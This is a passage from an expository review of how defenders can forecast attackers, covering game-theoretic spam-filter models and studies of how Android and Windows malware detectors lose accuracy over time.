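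This is of limited use to a defender because it requires both players to follow the procedure, and an attacker is free to ignore it. Guessing at random may also take a very long time. With two actions, about one guess in ten is within 5 percentage points of the true frequencies, but with ten actions, fewer than one in 2,500 would be that close for every action.

### How closely does security resemble the theorem?

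The theorem would support the word "impossible" in the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues if real attackers and defenders met its conditions. Some of those conditions fit security well, but others hardly fit.

Of the theorem's assumptions, private payoffs fit security best, since a defender rarely knows how much a spam campaign earns or what it costs to write a new tool. Young considers this lack of knowledge more important than exact optimisation because it is more realistic. But the theorem also requires that payoffs could lie anywhere in an interval. If the defender could narrow the attacker down to a finite list of types, he could work out a strategy for each type and give each some probability. His beliefs might then contain the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer require.

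Of the theorem's conditions, exact optimisation fits real attackers worst. Young finds little or no evidence that people optimise exactly, and a spammer who keeps using last month's program because it still works well enough is not doing so. Without this condition, the argument that a player never mixes fails. The theorem then no longer shows that real attackers are unpredictable, though they may still be hard to predict, since someone who optimises carelessly may also behave erratically.

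The players' interests are only partly opposed. Distorting the lettering in an image takes a spammer effort that doesn't benefit the defender, and blocking legitimate mail hurts the defender without helping the spammer. Foster and Young do extend their result to any finite game if normally distributed random amounts change the payoffs, but then they show only that failure has some positive probability, which could be tiny. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that rational learning can succeed in a class of games that includes coordination games, where players gain by making compatible choices, but this is of little use for spam filtering. It helps the defender more that some features are worth keeping for the spammer whatever the defender does, such as the web address in spam that sells something. The defender can predict those without solving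 any game.

The theorem also requires the same two players to keep the same payoffs forever. In practice, spammers come and go, and what they advertise changes, as it did with image spam. These changes make learning harder, but the theorem doesn't cover them. It concerns the very long run and gives no estimate of how well a defender could forecast next month's spam. The hopeful results have a similar weakness, as Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*. Kalai and Lehrer's condition doesn't guarantee even approximate equilibrium play in a game that is long but finite.

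Foster and Young's players observe every past move and choose at the same time. A defender sees mainly the attacks that he caught or that users reported, while a spammer can often test her messages against a filter before she sends them, which effectively lets her move second. In matching pennies, the defender can then predict that she will send whatever he doesn't check, but he still loses every day. To restore the original game, he has to hide his choice until she has made hers, which is one reason to use a randomised detector. If the attacker can't observe or anticipate what the defender does with a forecast, she can't respond to it, so acting on the forecast doesn't make it wrong.

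Finally, the theorem doesn't cover attackers who invent new actions. Both players in matching pennies know from the start that the only options are heads and tails, but a defender who listed the spammer's options early in 2007 might well have left out PDF attachments. If so, he couldn't have given them the right probability however long he had watched text and image spam. For a real defender, such inventions may be a bigger obstacle than the one the theorem describes.

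## Can the attacker's next move be calculated from goals and costs?

Foster and Young's theorem concerns players who don't know each other's payoffs, but a defender often knows something about an attacker's payoffs, such as that spam has to sell and that rewording it takes effort. If he knew what an attacker gains by getting an item through and what she loses by making each change, he could calculate her best response, as in the threshold example. Researchers have built detectors on this idea since 2004. The calculation works well in simulation, but defenders rarely have the numbers it requires.

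### A spammer who minimises her costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, began by writing down what each side wants. The attacker turns an item x into A(x), and the detector C gives the answer C(A(x)). If y is the true label, each side tries to maximise an average over all items:

Attacker: average of U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))

Defender: average of U_C(C(A(x)), y) − V

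U_A and U_C are the values that the two sides assign to the detector's answer. W is the cost of changing the item. V is the cost of measuring the features the detector uses, and it is close to zero for e-mail.

Their detector was naive Bayes, a common type of spam filter. It gives each word a score according to how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and flags the message if the total is too high. If a message is over the limit by g points, the attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that removes them:

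minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to total reduction in score ≥ g

This problem is NP-hard, but rounding the scores makes it quick to solve to any accuracy the attacker needs.

The attacker's best move depends on how she counts costs. Suppose that a message is 4 points over the limit, that adding "conference" takes off 4 points, and that adding "data" or "talk" takes off 2 each. If every added word costs the same, she adds "conference", because one word is enough. If the cost is the number of letters added, she adds "data" and "talk", which have 8 letters in total, while "conference" has 10.

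To anticipate her, the defender works out which original spam messages she would have turned into the message x′ that he has received:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x with A(x) = x′

In the threshold example with t = 6, this detector would flag the cluster of items just under 6. It would also let through an item with a score of 7, because an attacker would have disguised it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Getting a message through was worth 20 units to the simulated spammer, and adding or replacing a word cost 1. When blocking a legitimate message counted ten times as much as missing a spam message, the numbers of spam messages missed were:

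| Attack | Ordinary naive Bayes | Detector that anticipates the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, every spam message got past the ordinary filter, but the new detector did as well as if nobody had attacked. In the same test, the new detector blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Some legitimate messages look like undisguised spam, and the new detector could let them through because this spammer almost never sends undisguised spam.

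These are large improvements, but the detector used exactly the same gains, costs and permitted changes as the simulated spammer. The experiment shows how much a correct model of the attacker helps, without showing that a defender can obtain one.

The spammer in this model also assumes that the filter doesn't account for her disguises. If she knew that it did, she could send some of her spam undisguised, and the filter would classify it as legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues ran a longer contest in which the spammer studied the latest filter's decisions before each new attack, though she still modelled it as naive Bayes. When she could only add words, both sides kept changing their strategies. Words typical of legitimate mail became common in spam, so they stopped helping her and she dropped them. They then became signs of legitimate mail again, and she went back to using them. The defender's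 average payoff alternated between two values, which anyone who knew both sides' rules could have forecast.

### Moving at the same time, or after the defender

A more ambitious approach is to look for a Nash equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues considered this impractical in general because there are too many possible detectors. With only ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible messages and 2^1024 ways to label them, a number with 309 digits. They did prove that an equilibrium exists if every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible.

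Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, made the problem manageable by treating messages as points that can move smoothly. The defender chooses a list of weights w, while the sender moves each message from its original position xᵢ to a new one zᵢ. Both choose at the same time, and each tries to minimise a cost. In the version based on logistic regression, the costs are:

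Defender: Σᵢ aᵢ ℓ(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_D · ½‖w‖²

Sender: Σᵢ bᵢ ℓ(w·zᵢ, −1) + ρ_S · (1/n) Σᵢ ½‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here ℓ(s, y) = log(1 + e^(−ys)) is the loss for a message with score s and label y, where y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The defender wants each message to get its true label, while the sender wants them all to pass as legitimate. The numbers aᵢ and bᵢ set how much each message matters to each side. A large ρ_D keeps the defender's weights small, and a large ρ_S discourages the sender from moving messages far.

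An equilibrium exists if both losses are smooth and convex, both penalties are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a bounded, convex set of options. Brückner and colleagues prove that there is only one if three further conditions hold:

- The two losses have the same curvature at every score, as they do here.
- The penalties are heavy enough. In the logistic version, ρ_D · ρ_S must be at least n · Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ, which is 1 if all n messages have equal weight.
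- Either both sides give each message the same weight, or the cost of altering one message doesn't depend on how the sender alters the others.

If the sender can change messages easily, with ρ_S = 0.25, the defender needs a ρ_D of at least 4 to be sure of a single equilibrium. The defender has to rely less on the details of the training data because those details are more likely to change.

An equilibrium is a poor forecast unless it is unique. If there are several, the defender may prepare for one while the sender plays another, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave conditions for uniqueness, but Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof, and the 2012 paper replaced it.

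Brückner and colleagues checked the conditions on mail that an e-mail provider collected between 2007 and 2010. They repeatedly drew 400 messages and ran two algorithms from random starting points. Every run reached the same equilibrium whenever the penalties met the condition, and even when the product of the penalties was a quarter of the required value. With much lighter penalties, some runs failed to converge or ended up at different equilibria. The test confirms the mathematics but doesn't measure whether spammers play the equilibrium.

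In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer modelled the case where the defender commits first, as in strategic classification. The defender then minimises his cost with each zᵢ replaced by the sender's best response to w. Brückner and colleagues recommend this model when the sender has full information about the filter, but they think that assumption is usually too pessimistic because e-mail providers don't publish complete descriptions of their defences. But spammers can learn a good deal by sending test messages.

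The order of moves affects what the defender can calculate. When both sides move at once, a detector in equilibrium is stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, because it is the best one for the data it brings about. A defender who commits first can look for the optimal detector instead. In the threshold example with legitimate mail, no single threshold is stable, so the simultaneous game has no equilibrium in which the defender always picks the same threshold. If the defender commits first, the optimal threshold is 5.

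### What the defender has to know

All of these models require the defender to supply facts about the attacker. In the threshold example, the result depends heavily on the attacker's gain-to-cost ratio r, which is her gain from getting an item through divided by the cost of lowering its score by one point. She disguises items that score between t and t + r, so the detector catches a share of (10 − t − r)/10, or nothing if that is negative. The original example had a threshold of 5 and r = 3. The table shows what the same detector catches against attackers with different values of r.

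| Gain-to-cost ratio | Threshold the attackers believe in | Share of malicious items caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40% |
| 3 | 5 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 30% |

The last two rows show what happens when attackers are wrong about the threshold. If they think it is still 6, they lower their items to just under 6, and the detector catches them all. If they think it is 4, they waste effort lowering items further than necessary and give up on those that score above 7. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer makes neither mistake because she knows every parameter of the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker who has to learn about the filter by sending it messages.

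Costs are hard to estimate even for someone who understands the spam business. Lowd and Meek assign each feature a cost per unit of change and add up the costs. This is simple, but the defender still has to find the cost for every feature. The cost per message also depends on the size of the campaign, as well as on the difficulty of the change. Spammers write a template that a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) turns into many messages. If rewriting the template takes an hour and the botnet sends a million copies, the cost per message is close to zero. For someone who writes to ten selected victims, the same hour is a large cost per message.

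The defender must also list what attackers can do. In Dalvi and colleagues' tests, the ordinary filter still caught 73 spam messages when the spammer could only swap synonyms, but none when the spammer could add words. A model limited to these two attacks assigns zero probability to a spammer moving the text into an image.

Attackers' goals vary too. A spammer who is selling something has to keep the message readable and usually needs a working link, while someone who only wants to flood a mailbox can send anything. Brückner and colleagues combine all senders, legitimate and abusive, into a single player with different weights for different messages. That keeps the mathematics simple, but a mix of attackers can behave differently from one average attacker. Suppose attackers with ratios of 1, 3 and 5 each send a third of the malicious items. At t = 5, the detector catches 20% of the items,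 exactly as if every ratio were 3, so the defender can't tell from the catch rate at that threshold alone which situation he is in. If he raises the threshold to 7, he still catches about 7% from the mix, but he would catch nothing from attackers who all had a ratio of 3.

A wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. In the version of the example with legitimate mail, a threshold of 5 is a best choice for all three ratios. Lowering it by one point catches at most another 10% of malicious items and always blocks another 20% of legitimate ones. The defender can therefore choose the right threshold even if he is badly wrong about how many attacks will get past it. This result depends on the numbers in the example, but it is a reason to check which decisions change when the guess about the attacker changes.

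### Replacing knowledge with probabilities

Game theorists usually handle missing information with a Bayesian game. Each player has a type, such as a gain-to-cost ratio, which only that player knows. In the standard version, both players know how likely each type is. The defender then chooses the detector that does best on average over the attacker's types, given how each type would act. In 2013, Großhans and co-authors applied this approach to regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class.

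But a spammer and a defender have no obvious reason to agree on the probabilities of the types. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, use adversarial risk analysis, which drops this requirement. The defender describes his own uncertainty about the attacker with a probability distribution, and he doesn't need the attacker to share it or even know about it. The method has four steps:

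1. The defender trains an ordinary detector on data that he assumes nobody has tampered with. This gives him the shares of spam and legitimate mail and the probability of each message within each class.
2. He writes down the attacker's decision. She picks the change with the highest expected value, which depends on what it costs, what she gains if the message gets through, what she loses if it doesn't, and how likely she thinks the filter is to catch it.
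3. He doesn't know these quantities, so he draws them at random from his distribution, works out the attacker's best change, and repeats this many times. The fraction of runs in which she turns message x into x′ is his estimate of the probability P(x → x′).
4. When he receives x′, he adds up all the ways in which it could have started as spam. If both kinds of error are equally bad, he flags it when

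P(spam) · Σₓ P(x → x′) · P(x | spam) > P(legitimate) · P(x′ | legitimate)

For example, suppose that half of all mail is spam and that a message arrives containing only "cheap" and "meeting". Messages with exactly these two words make up 0.1% of original spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, so an ordinary filter lets the message through. But messages containing only "cheap" make up 2% of original spam. If the simulated spammer adds "meeting" to such a message in 700 of 1,000 runs, and leaves a message that already has both words unchanged in 900 of 1,000, then the two-word message makes up 0.7 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.49% of spam after the spammer's changes. That is more than 0.5%, so the defender flags the message. If the spammer had added "meeting" in only 100 runs, the share would have been 0.29%, and the defender would have let the message through.

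The second step leads to a regress, because the attacker's estimate of her chances depends on what she thinks the defender will do, which depends on what she thinks he expects from her, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information. In their experiments they stop early and centre the attacker's estimate on the defender's probability that the message is spam, with some spread around it.

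They tested the method on 4,601 e-mails, 1,813 of them spam, described by whether each of 54 words occurs. The simulated spammer could add one word to each message. With little uncertainty about the spammer and both kinds of error counted equally, the new detector classified 91.9% of messages correctly and missed 17.7% of the spam. Ordinary naive Bayes got 76.1% right and missed half the spam. (The published table also gives naive Bayes a false-positive rate of 68%, which must be a misprint, since its accuracy implies about 7%.)

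When the spammer could add two words, Naveiro and colleagues used a faster approximation and two more collections of mail. Naive Bayes missed all the spam in both. The new detector missed 5.7% of the spam in one and 30.5% in the other, where it also blocked 13.2% of legitimate mail.

The calculation takes more computation as attackers get more freedom. With 54 words, each present or absent, there are 2^54 possible messages, about 18 quadrillion, and in principle the defender has to simulate the attacker's choice for every one that could have been changed into the message he received. Limiting the attacker to one added word leaves at most 55 possible originals. Checking a random half of them roughly halved the typical running time and reduced accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%. The one-word limit makes the method practical, but it also means the defender can anticipate only attacks that add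 no more than one word.

### When the probabilities are wrong

In the main experiment, the defender had very accurate beliefs about the spammer's gains and costs. Getting a message through was worth 5 to the spammer, and adding a word cost her 0.5. The defender's distribution for the gain had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the one for the cost was centred on 0.5 and ran from 0.4 to 0.6. Even so, the detector got worse as the defender became less sure of the spammer's own estimate of her chance of being caught.

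Naveiro and colleagues then let the spammer's estimate of her chances differ from the value the defender had assumed. They compared their detector, which allows for uncertainty about that value, with a conventional game-theoretic one, which treats it as certain. When the spammer's estimate was close to the assumed value, the conventional detector did as well or better, because allowing for uncertainty made a correct forecast less precise. When her estimate was further away, the conventional detector lost accuracy, while the new detector stayed above 87% in every test.

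But these tests scattered the spammer's estimates around the defender's assumption, so the errors went in both directions. They don't cover a defender who is wrong in the same direction about every attacker. In the threshold example, a defender who thinks ratios of 1 and 3 are equally likely expects to catch 30% of malicious items at t = 5. If the ratio is really 5, he catches none. Running more simulations can't correct this, because they only calculate more exactly what his own beliefs imply.

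The errors can hurt legitimate senders as well. If spammers never add "meeting", the defender who expected it in 700 runs out of 1,000 blocks legitimate messages with those two words for no benefit. If spammers don't disguise their messages, a detector designed for disguised spam may let ordinary spam through. In Naveiro and colleagues' experiments, as in Dalvi and colleagues', the detector cleared some suspicious-looking mail because the simulated spammer would have altered it. This helped it beat even the ordinary filter on unattacked mail, but the advantage depends on real spammers disguising their messages as diligently as the simulated ones.

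The defender can at least correct its probability distributions if later attacks contradict them. Naveiro and colleagues suggest using Bayesian updating to learn the attacker's values from repeated play, though they don't test this. For this to work, the defender's starting beliefs would have to give the truth some probability, as in Kalai and Lehrer's result.

### Limiting how far attackers can go

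A defender who can't estimate the cost of each change can instead limit how much an attacker may alter an item. Benfield and colleagues do this by requiring a minimum similarity between the old and new message, and they tested their approach on real messages from later years instead of simulated attacks. They used two collections, one of 68,338 e-mails from 1993 to 2006 and a much larger one of Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories. They trained detectors on the earliest 2,000 items in each collection and then measured performance year by year.

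An ordinary logistic regression classifier tended to get worse over time on the e-mails but not on the reviews, perhaps because fake reviewers changed their methods less. The detectors trained against a restricted attacker beat the ordinary classifier in every year on both collections. Benfield and colleagues also ran Brückner and Scheffer's defender-first model from 2011, which penalizes the attacker for the straight-line distance she moves each item. It beat the ordinary classifier in many of the e-mail years but struggled to do so on the reviews. The 2011 model and the restricted-attacker model measure change differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

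Benfield and colleagues found that their detector performed worse when the imagined attacker had too much freedom. The loosest of the three similarity limits they compared (0.9, 0.99 and 0.999) consistently gave the lowest median performance. They also varied how many training messages the attacker could rewrite. Allowing ten worked best in 2001 and 2006, but it did worse than allowing fewer in 2002 and 2003.

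This is better evidence than a simulated attack, because the later messages came from people who had never seen the model. But the main comparison uses the best settings for each test year, and a defender in 2001 couldn't have known which settings would suit that year's mail. The tests also don't separate spammers' adaptations from every other change in e-mail over more than a decade. They show that preparing for a plausible attacker can help with later data, but they are much weaker evidence that the model predicted what spammers did.

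### Do attack costs stay the same?

All these models treat the cost of a change as a constant. In the synonym attack, Dalvi and colleagues assign a cost of one unit to each replaced word, which makes sense if someone has to find each replacement and check that the message still works as a sales pitch. A language model can rewrite the whole message at once, so changing forty words takes hardly more effort than changing four, and a budget of 20 replacements no longer limits the spammer. The defender would need a different cost function, because a fixed cost per word doesn't describe this kind of rewriting.

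Even a steady fall in costs can quickly make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose the gain-to-cost ratio is 1 when the defender measures it, and the cost of each point then halves every year while the gain stays the same. With the threshold at 5, the defender catches 40% of malicious items at first, 30% after one year, 10% after two, and none after three. The error grows faster in the second year than in the first, so a small early loss does not mean that later losses will be small.

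Tests of what AI systems can do only partly show how fast attack costs are falling. A system that completes a hacking task in a laboratory shows that an attack is possible, but not how much it would cost. The attacker's costs include computing time, failed attempts, and the work of checking the results and turning them into money. For a spam filter, the useful figure would be the cost of getting one more working message past it, measured again whenever better tools appear.

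Some changes should stay hard for attackers longer than others. Better writing tools make spam easier to reword, but a seller still has to tell the reader where to buy. A forecast that spam will include some way to reach the seller should therefore hold longer than a forecast about its wording, although the way to reach the seller may change from a link to a phone number.

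## What do records of past attacks show, and what do they hide?

Defenders who can't calculate attackers' next moves can instead look up how quickly earlier detectors lost accuracy and assume that theirs will decline at about the same rate. Most published measurements concern malware, because researchers have large public collections of dated programs. Detectors in these studies often became much less accurate within a year or two. But the measured rate also depends on the collection, how the researchers dated the programs, and which features the detector used, so it is weaker evidence about attackers than it seems.

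### Testing in time order

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked whether Android malware detectors were as good as published results suggested. They took 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a research archive of apps from Google Play and other markets. The apps dated from 2014 to 2016, and about 10% were malware. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners. They counted an app as malware if at least four scanners flagged it, and as legitimate if none did.

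They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious items that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Earlier papers had reported detector scores of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Pendlebury and colleagues tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, in four ways. DREBIN checks an app for particular web addresses and system functions, and MaMaDroid checks how the app's functions call one another.

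| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Take malware and legitimate apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last test resembles real use. Cross-validation gives higher scores because malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code, and a random split puts relatives of almost every test item into the training data. The training data then includes families that didn't yet exist when the detector would have gone into service. If the malware and the legitimate apps come from different periods, the detector can learn to tell the periods apart instead, for example by checking for a recently introduced Android function.

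A detector's score also depends on the share of malware in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate apps. Its F1 score is 0.77 if 10% of the apps are malware, but 0.94 if 90% are. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 even on apps from later years. A program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95, so these high scores are not good evidence that the detectors resist drift.

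They therefore proposed three rules. All training items must be older than all test items, the malware and legitimate items in each test must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test must be realistic. To summarise how a detector does over time, they use the area under time:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σₖ (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in the k-th test period, such as a month, and N is the number of periods. AUT is close to a plain average, so a detector that stays at 0.7 has the same AUT as one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5. A defender who wants to forecast next year's performance also needs the individual scores.

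### How quickly have detectors aged?

Some measured declines are steep. *Moirae* (2026), a paper on a new Android detector, reports tests of older methods trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. One method's accuracy fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021, and another's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.60.

The pattern is less regular for Windows malware. In *BODMAS*, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues released a dataset of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 legitimate Windows programs, with malware from August 2019 to September 2020. They tested four detectors trained on older collections month by month, without retraining. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, on each detector's own validation data and in four of the twelve test months.

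| Detector and training data | Validation | Oct 2019 | Feb 2020 | Jun 2020 | Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, Ember (2017–18) | 98.6 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 97.8 | 92.1 |
| Decision trees, UCSB (mostly 2017–18) | 92.1 | 71.1 | 68.4 | 83.2 | 56.0 |
| Decision trees, SOREL-20M (2017–19) | 98.8 | 97.7 | 95.7 | 98.9 | 95.7 |
| Neural network, SOREL-20M (2017–19) | 98.0 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 96.7 | 82.9 |

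All four detectors improved between February and June, although nobody had updated them. The neural network then went from missing about 6% of malware in June to about 29% in September, whereas a straight line fitted to the earlier months would have predicted further improvement. The monthly mix of malware can make an old detector look better for a while, so a few good months don't show that it has stopped ageing.

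The training data mattered too. The UCSB detector did worst, probably because its training set consisted mostly of packed malware, which hides its code by compressing or encrypting it. The two SOREL-20M detectors were trained on the same collection, but their scores were 13 points apart by September.

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that detectors age steadily. It follows several detectors based on a language model through nine months of the BODMAS data and finds no consistent trend in how much malware they caught. But a test for a trend can easily miss a moderate one when it has only nine monthly values. The language model is also newer than the attacks, so its training data may have included reports about these samples.

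The same detectors did much worse on SOREL-20M, where they missed about half of the malware at the thresholds chosen on BODMAS. That malware is older than the BODMAS samples, so the new attacks of 2019 and 2020 can't explain the failure. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study that used six public Windows datasets.

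### Two datasets from the same years

Even tests that follow Pendlebury and colleagues' rules can disagree widely. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years, 2014 to 2018. Each has about 250,000 apps from that period, and both had appeared in papers at leading security conferences. For each year from 2014 to 2017, Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on that year's apps and tested them on the next year's. The table shows each detector's average AUT over the four tests, with its lowest and highest results in brackets.

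| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.86 (0.80–0.90) | 0.70 (0.64–0.79) |
| DeepDrebin | 0.89 (0.84–0.92) | 0.68 (0.52–0.82) |
| MalScan | 0.72 (0.65–0.87) | 0.56 (0.42–0.83) |
| RAMDA | 0.73 (0.59–0.81) | 0.57 (0.44–0.74) |
| HCC | 0.90 (0.86–0.91) | 0.71 (0.62–0.82) |

Every detector did worse on Transcendent, by 0.16 to 0.21 on average. The result also depended on the starting year. On Transcendent, DeepDrebin scored 0.52 when trained on data from 2016 and 0.82 when trained on data from 2017. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". Because of it, a test with a single starting year is weak evidence of how fast a detector will age in general.

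Some of the gap between the datasets probably reflects where the apps came from. In APIGraph, almost all the legitimate apps were available on Google Play, while 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware archive. Chow and colleagues tested how much such a difference can matter by building new datasets without any time order. DREBIN scored 0.78 when they trained and tested it on Google Play apps, but only 0.27 when they tested it on apps from other markets. It scored 0.90 when all the legitimate apps came from Google Play and all the malware from other markets. That fell to 0.08 when they swapped the markets in the test data, so DREBIN had mostly learned to recognise the market.

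These tests involve no passage of time, yet the drop from 0.78 to 0.27 is larger than DREBIN's drop from 0.91 to 0.58 in Pendlebury and colleagues' time-ordered test. If a collection's sources change from year to year, the result can look like attackers adapting rapidly.

The choice of dates also had a large effect. Transcendent dates each app by a timestamp inside its file, which is supposed to show when the developer built it. With these timestamps, detectors trained on 2016 stayed fairly stable through 2017 and 2018. When Chow and colleagues instead used the dates on which AndroZoo collected the apps, all five detectors declined more over most of the same period. A file timestamp can put an app into the 2016 training data even if nobody could have seen it until 2018, which gives the detector information from the future.

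The record of a past year can change later. Chow and colleagues followed Transcendent's rules to draw new samples for 2014 to 2018 from AndroZoo as it stood in 2025. The mix of malware families differed markedly from that in the original dataset, because AndroZoo had since added malware with old file dates. When they left out everything added after the original sampling, their samples came much closer to the original.

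The datasets also define malware differently. APIGraph requires at least 15 scanners to flag an app, while Transcendent requires four. In AndroZoo, a threshold of four includes 44% of the malware, and a threshold of 15 includes 14%. Raising the threshold had little direct effect on the mix of families, but it changed the mix of markets, which affects the scores.

Chow and colleagues then followed their own recommendations and collected 159,839 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023. Detectors trained on one year's apps and tested on the next year's had an AUT between 0.22 and 0.65, and four of the five had a lower average AUT than on either of the older datasets. These results are a reason to distrust old benchmark results, but they don't show that attackers now adapt faster, because the markets and how the apps were dated also changed.

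A measured rate of drift therefore depends on attackers, legitimate developers, the people who collected the data, and the detector. Agreement between studies can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because they often share data. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original paper, confirms the original findings on the 259,230 apps in the Transcendent dataset, but the first three years of that dataset are the original TESSERACT data. Defenders can use these results to decide that they need to monitor their detectors, but they need dated samples from their own users to estimate how quickly performance will decline.

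The same caution applies outside malware, as the contrast between e-mail and Amazon reviews in Benfield and colleagues' tests suggests.

### New families and changes within families

An old detector can fail because a new malware family appears or because a familiar family changes. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, a 2023 study of Transcendent, Chow, Kan and colleagues separated these two causes. They trained a detector on the first six months of data. For each later month, they trained a second detector on the same data plus half of that month's apps, then tested both detectors on the other half. Malware that only the second detector caught showed what the first had failed to learn.

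Two families accounted for most of the decline. Dnotua was absent from the first six months and became common from month 31. Airpush was present from the start but changed. Adding six months of Dnotua samples to the training data improved detection a great deal, but Airpush still caused drops in some months.

They also trained a separate detector for each of the five largest families, using only legitimate apps and that family's samples from the first six months in which they had enough of them. The table compares how much of each family's later malware its own detector caught with the best result from any of the other four detectors.

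| Family | Caught by its own detector | Best result from another family's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% | 7% |
| Dnotua | 99% | 1% |
| Dowgin | 84% | 61% |
| Airpush | 51% | 19% |
| Kuguo | 37% | 94% |

Old samples of Revmob and Dnotua remained an excellent guide to new ones. Revmob apps kept contacting the same web addresses, so the detector's two most important features never changed. Early samples of Airpush and Kuguo were a much poorer guide to later ones.

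Detectors can sometimes catch a family that is missing from their training data. The detector trained on Dowgin caught 94% of Kuguo, far more than the one trained on Kuguo itself. But detectors trained on other families caught at most 1% of Dnotua, so studying the first 30 months, however closely, would not have taught a defender to recognise it. Similarly, defenders could not have foreseen PDF spam from records of text and image spam.

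Researchers disagree about whether drift comes mainly from changes to existing malware families or from new families. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) identifies changes to existing families as the main source. Yang and colleagues link the growing number of missed attacks in the BODMAS tests to unseen families. The balance can differ even between datasets from the same years. New families steadily replaced old ones in the Transcendent dataset, while APIGraph showed no clear trend.

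None of these results establishes that attackers were responding to a detector. For example, Dowgin and Kuguo are adware, which is software that makes money by showing unwanted advertisements, and an advertising company might move to a new web address for business reasons.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) separates ordinary drift from evasion by adding simulated attacks to a record of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. As the gap between the training year and the test year grew, detectors got worse on both unaltered and altered apps, but the attacks succeeded more often only in some settings. A detector outdated by ordinary drift may therefore also be easier to evade, though the simulated attacks altered only the apps' features and produced no working malware.

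### A feature that hardly changed

Whether malware drifts at all can depend on what the researcher measures. In *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) studied more than 3,500 Windows malware samples from three families, spanning more than five years. An antivirus company had already unpacked the samples, so their program code was visible.

They used two kinds of features. One was pairs of neighbouring bytes, the raw numbers that make up a file. The other was pairs of neighbouring instructions, such as "move" followed by "add". To follow a family over time, they picked an early sample at random and measured how similar each later sample was to it:

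similarity(A, B) = A · B / (|A| |B|)

Here A and B are lists of how often each pair occurs in the two samples. For instructions, each pair is also weighted by how rare it is. The similarity is 1 if the pairs occur in the same proportions, and 0 if the samples have no pairs in common.

Singh and colleagues found that similarity based on instruction pairs didn't fall as the malware evolved, though they had expected it to. The samples formed several flat bands, as if each family consisted of a few different programs that its developers kept using throughout. Similarity based on byte pairs was also stable in two of the families, but in the third, Agent, it jumped between about 0.73 and 0.98.

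They also trained four types of classifier on older samples and again on newer ones. For three of them, the choice changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The fourth, a nearest-neighbour method, was 71% accurate when trained on the older samples but 45% accurate when trained on the newer ones, so newer data isn't always better.

Their explanation is that malware writers changed the packing but not the program inside it. This fits the idea that attackers change whatever is easiest to change. An automatic packer can produce thousands of different-looking files from one program, while rewriting the program takes work. The data would therefore change constantly for a detector that examines only packed files, but very little for one that can unpack them.

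The evidence for five years of stability is weaker than it seems. According to the dates in their file headers, 1,548 of the 1,902 Agent samples come from three moments in December 2008. Malware analysts also group samples into families partly by shared code, so they might have put later samples that differed too much in another family. Singh and colleagues warn against applying the result to malware in general.

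File-header dates are also easy to forge. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared the header dates of 2.9 million Windows programs with the dates on which VirusTotal first received the files. The two often disagreed, about as often for legitimate programs as for malware. Some attackers falsify header dates to mislead investigators, and some ordinary development tools replace them with arbitrary values. Raff and Kapoor also tried to estimate the first-seen dates from the files' contents with machine learning, but none of their models could put the files in a useful chronological order.

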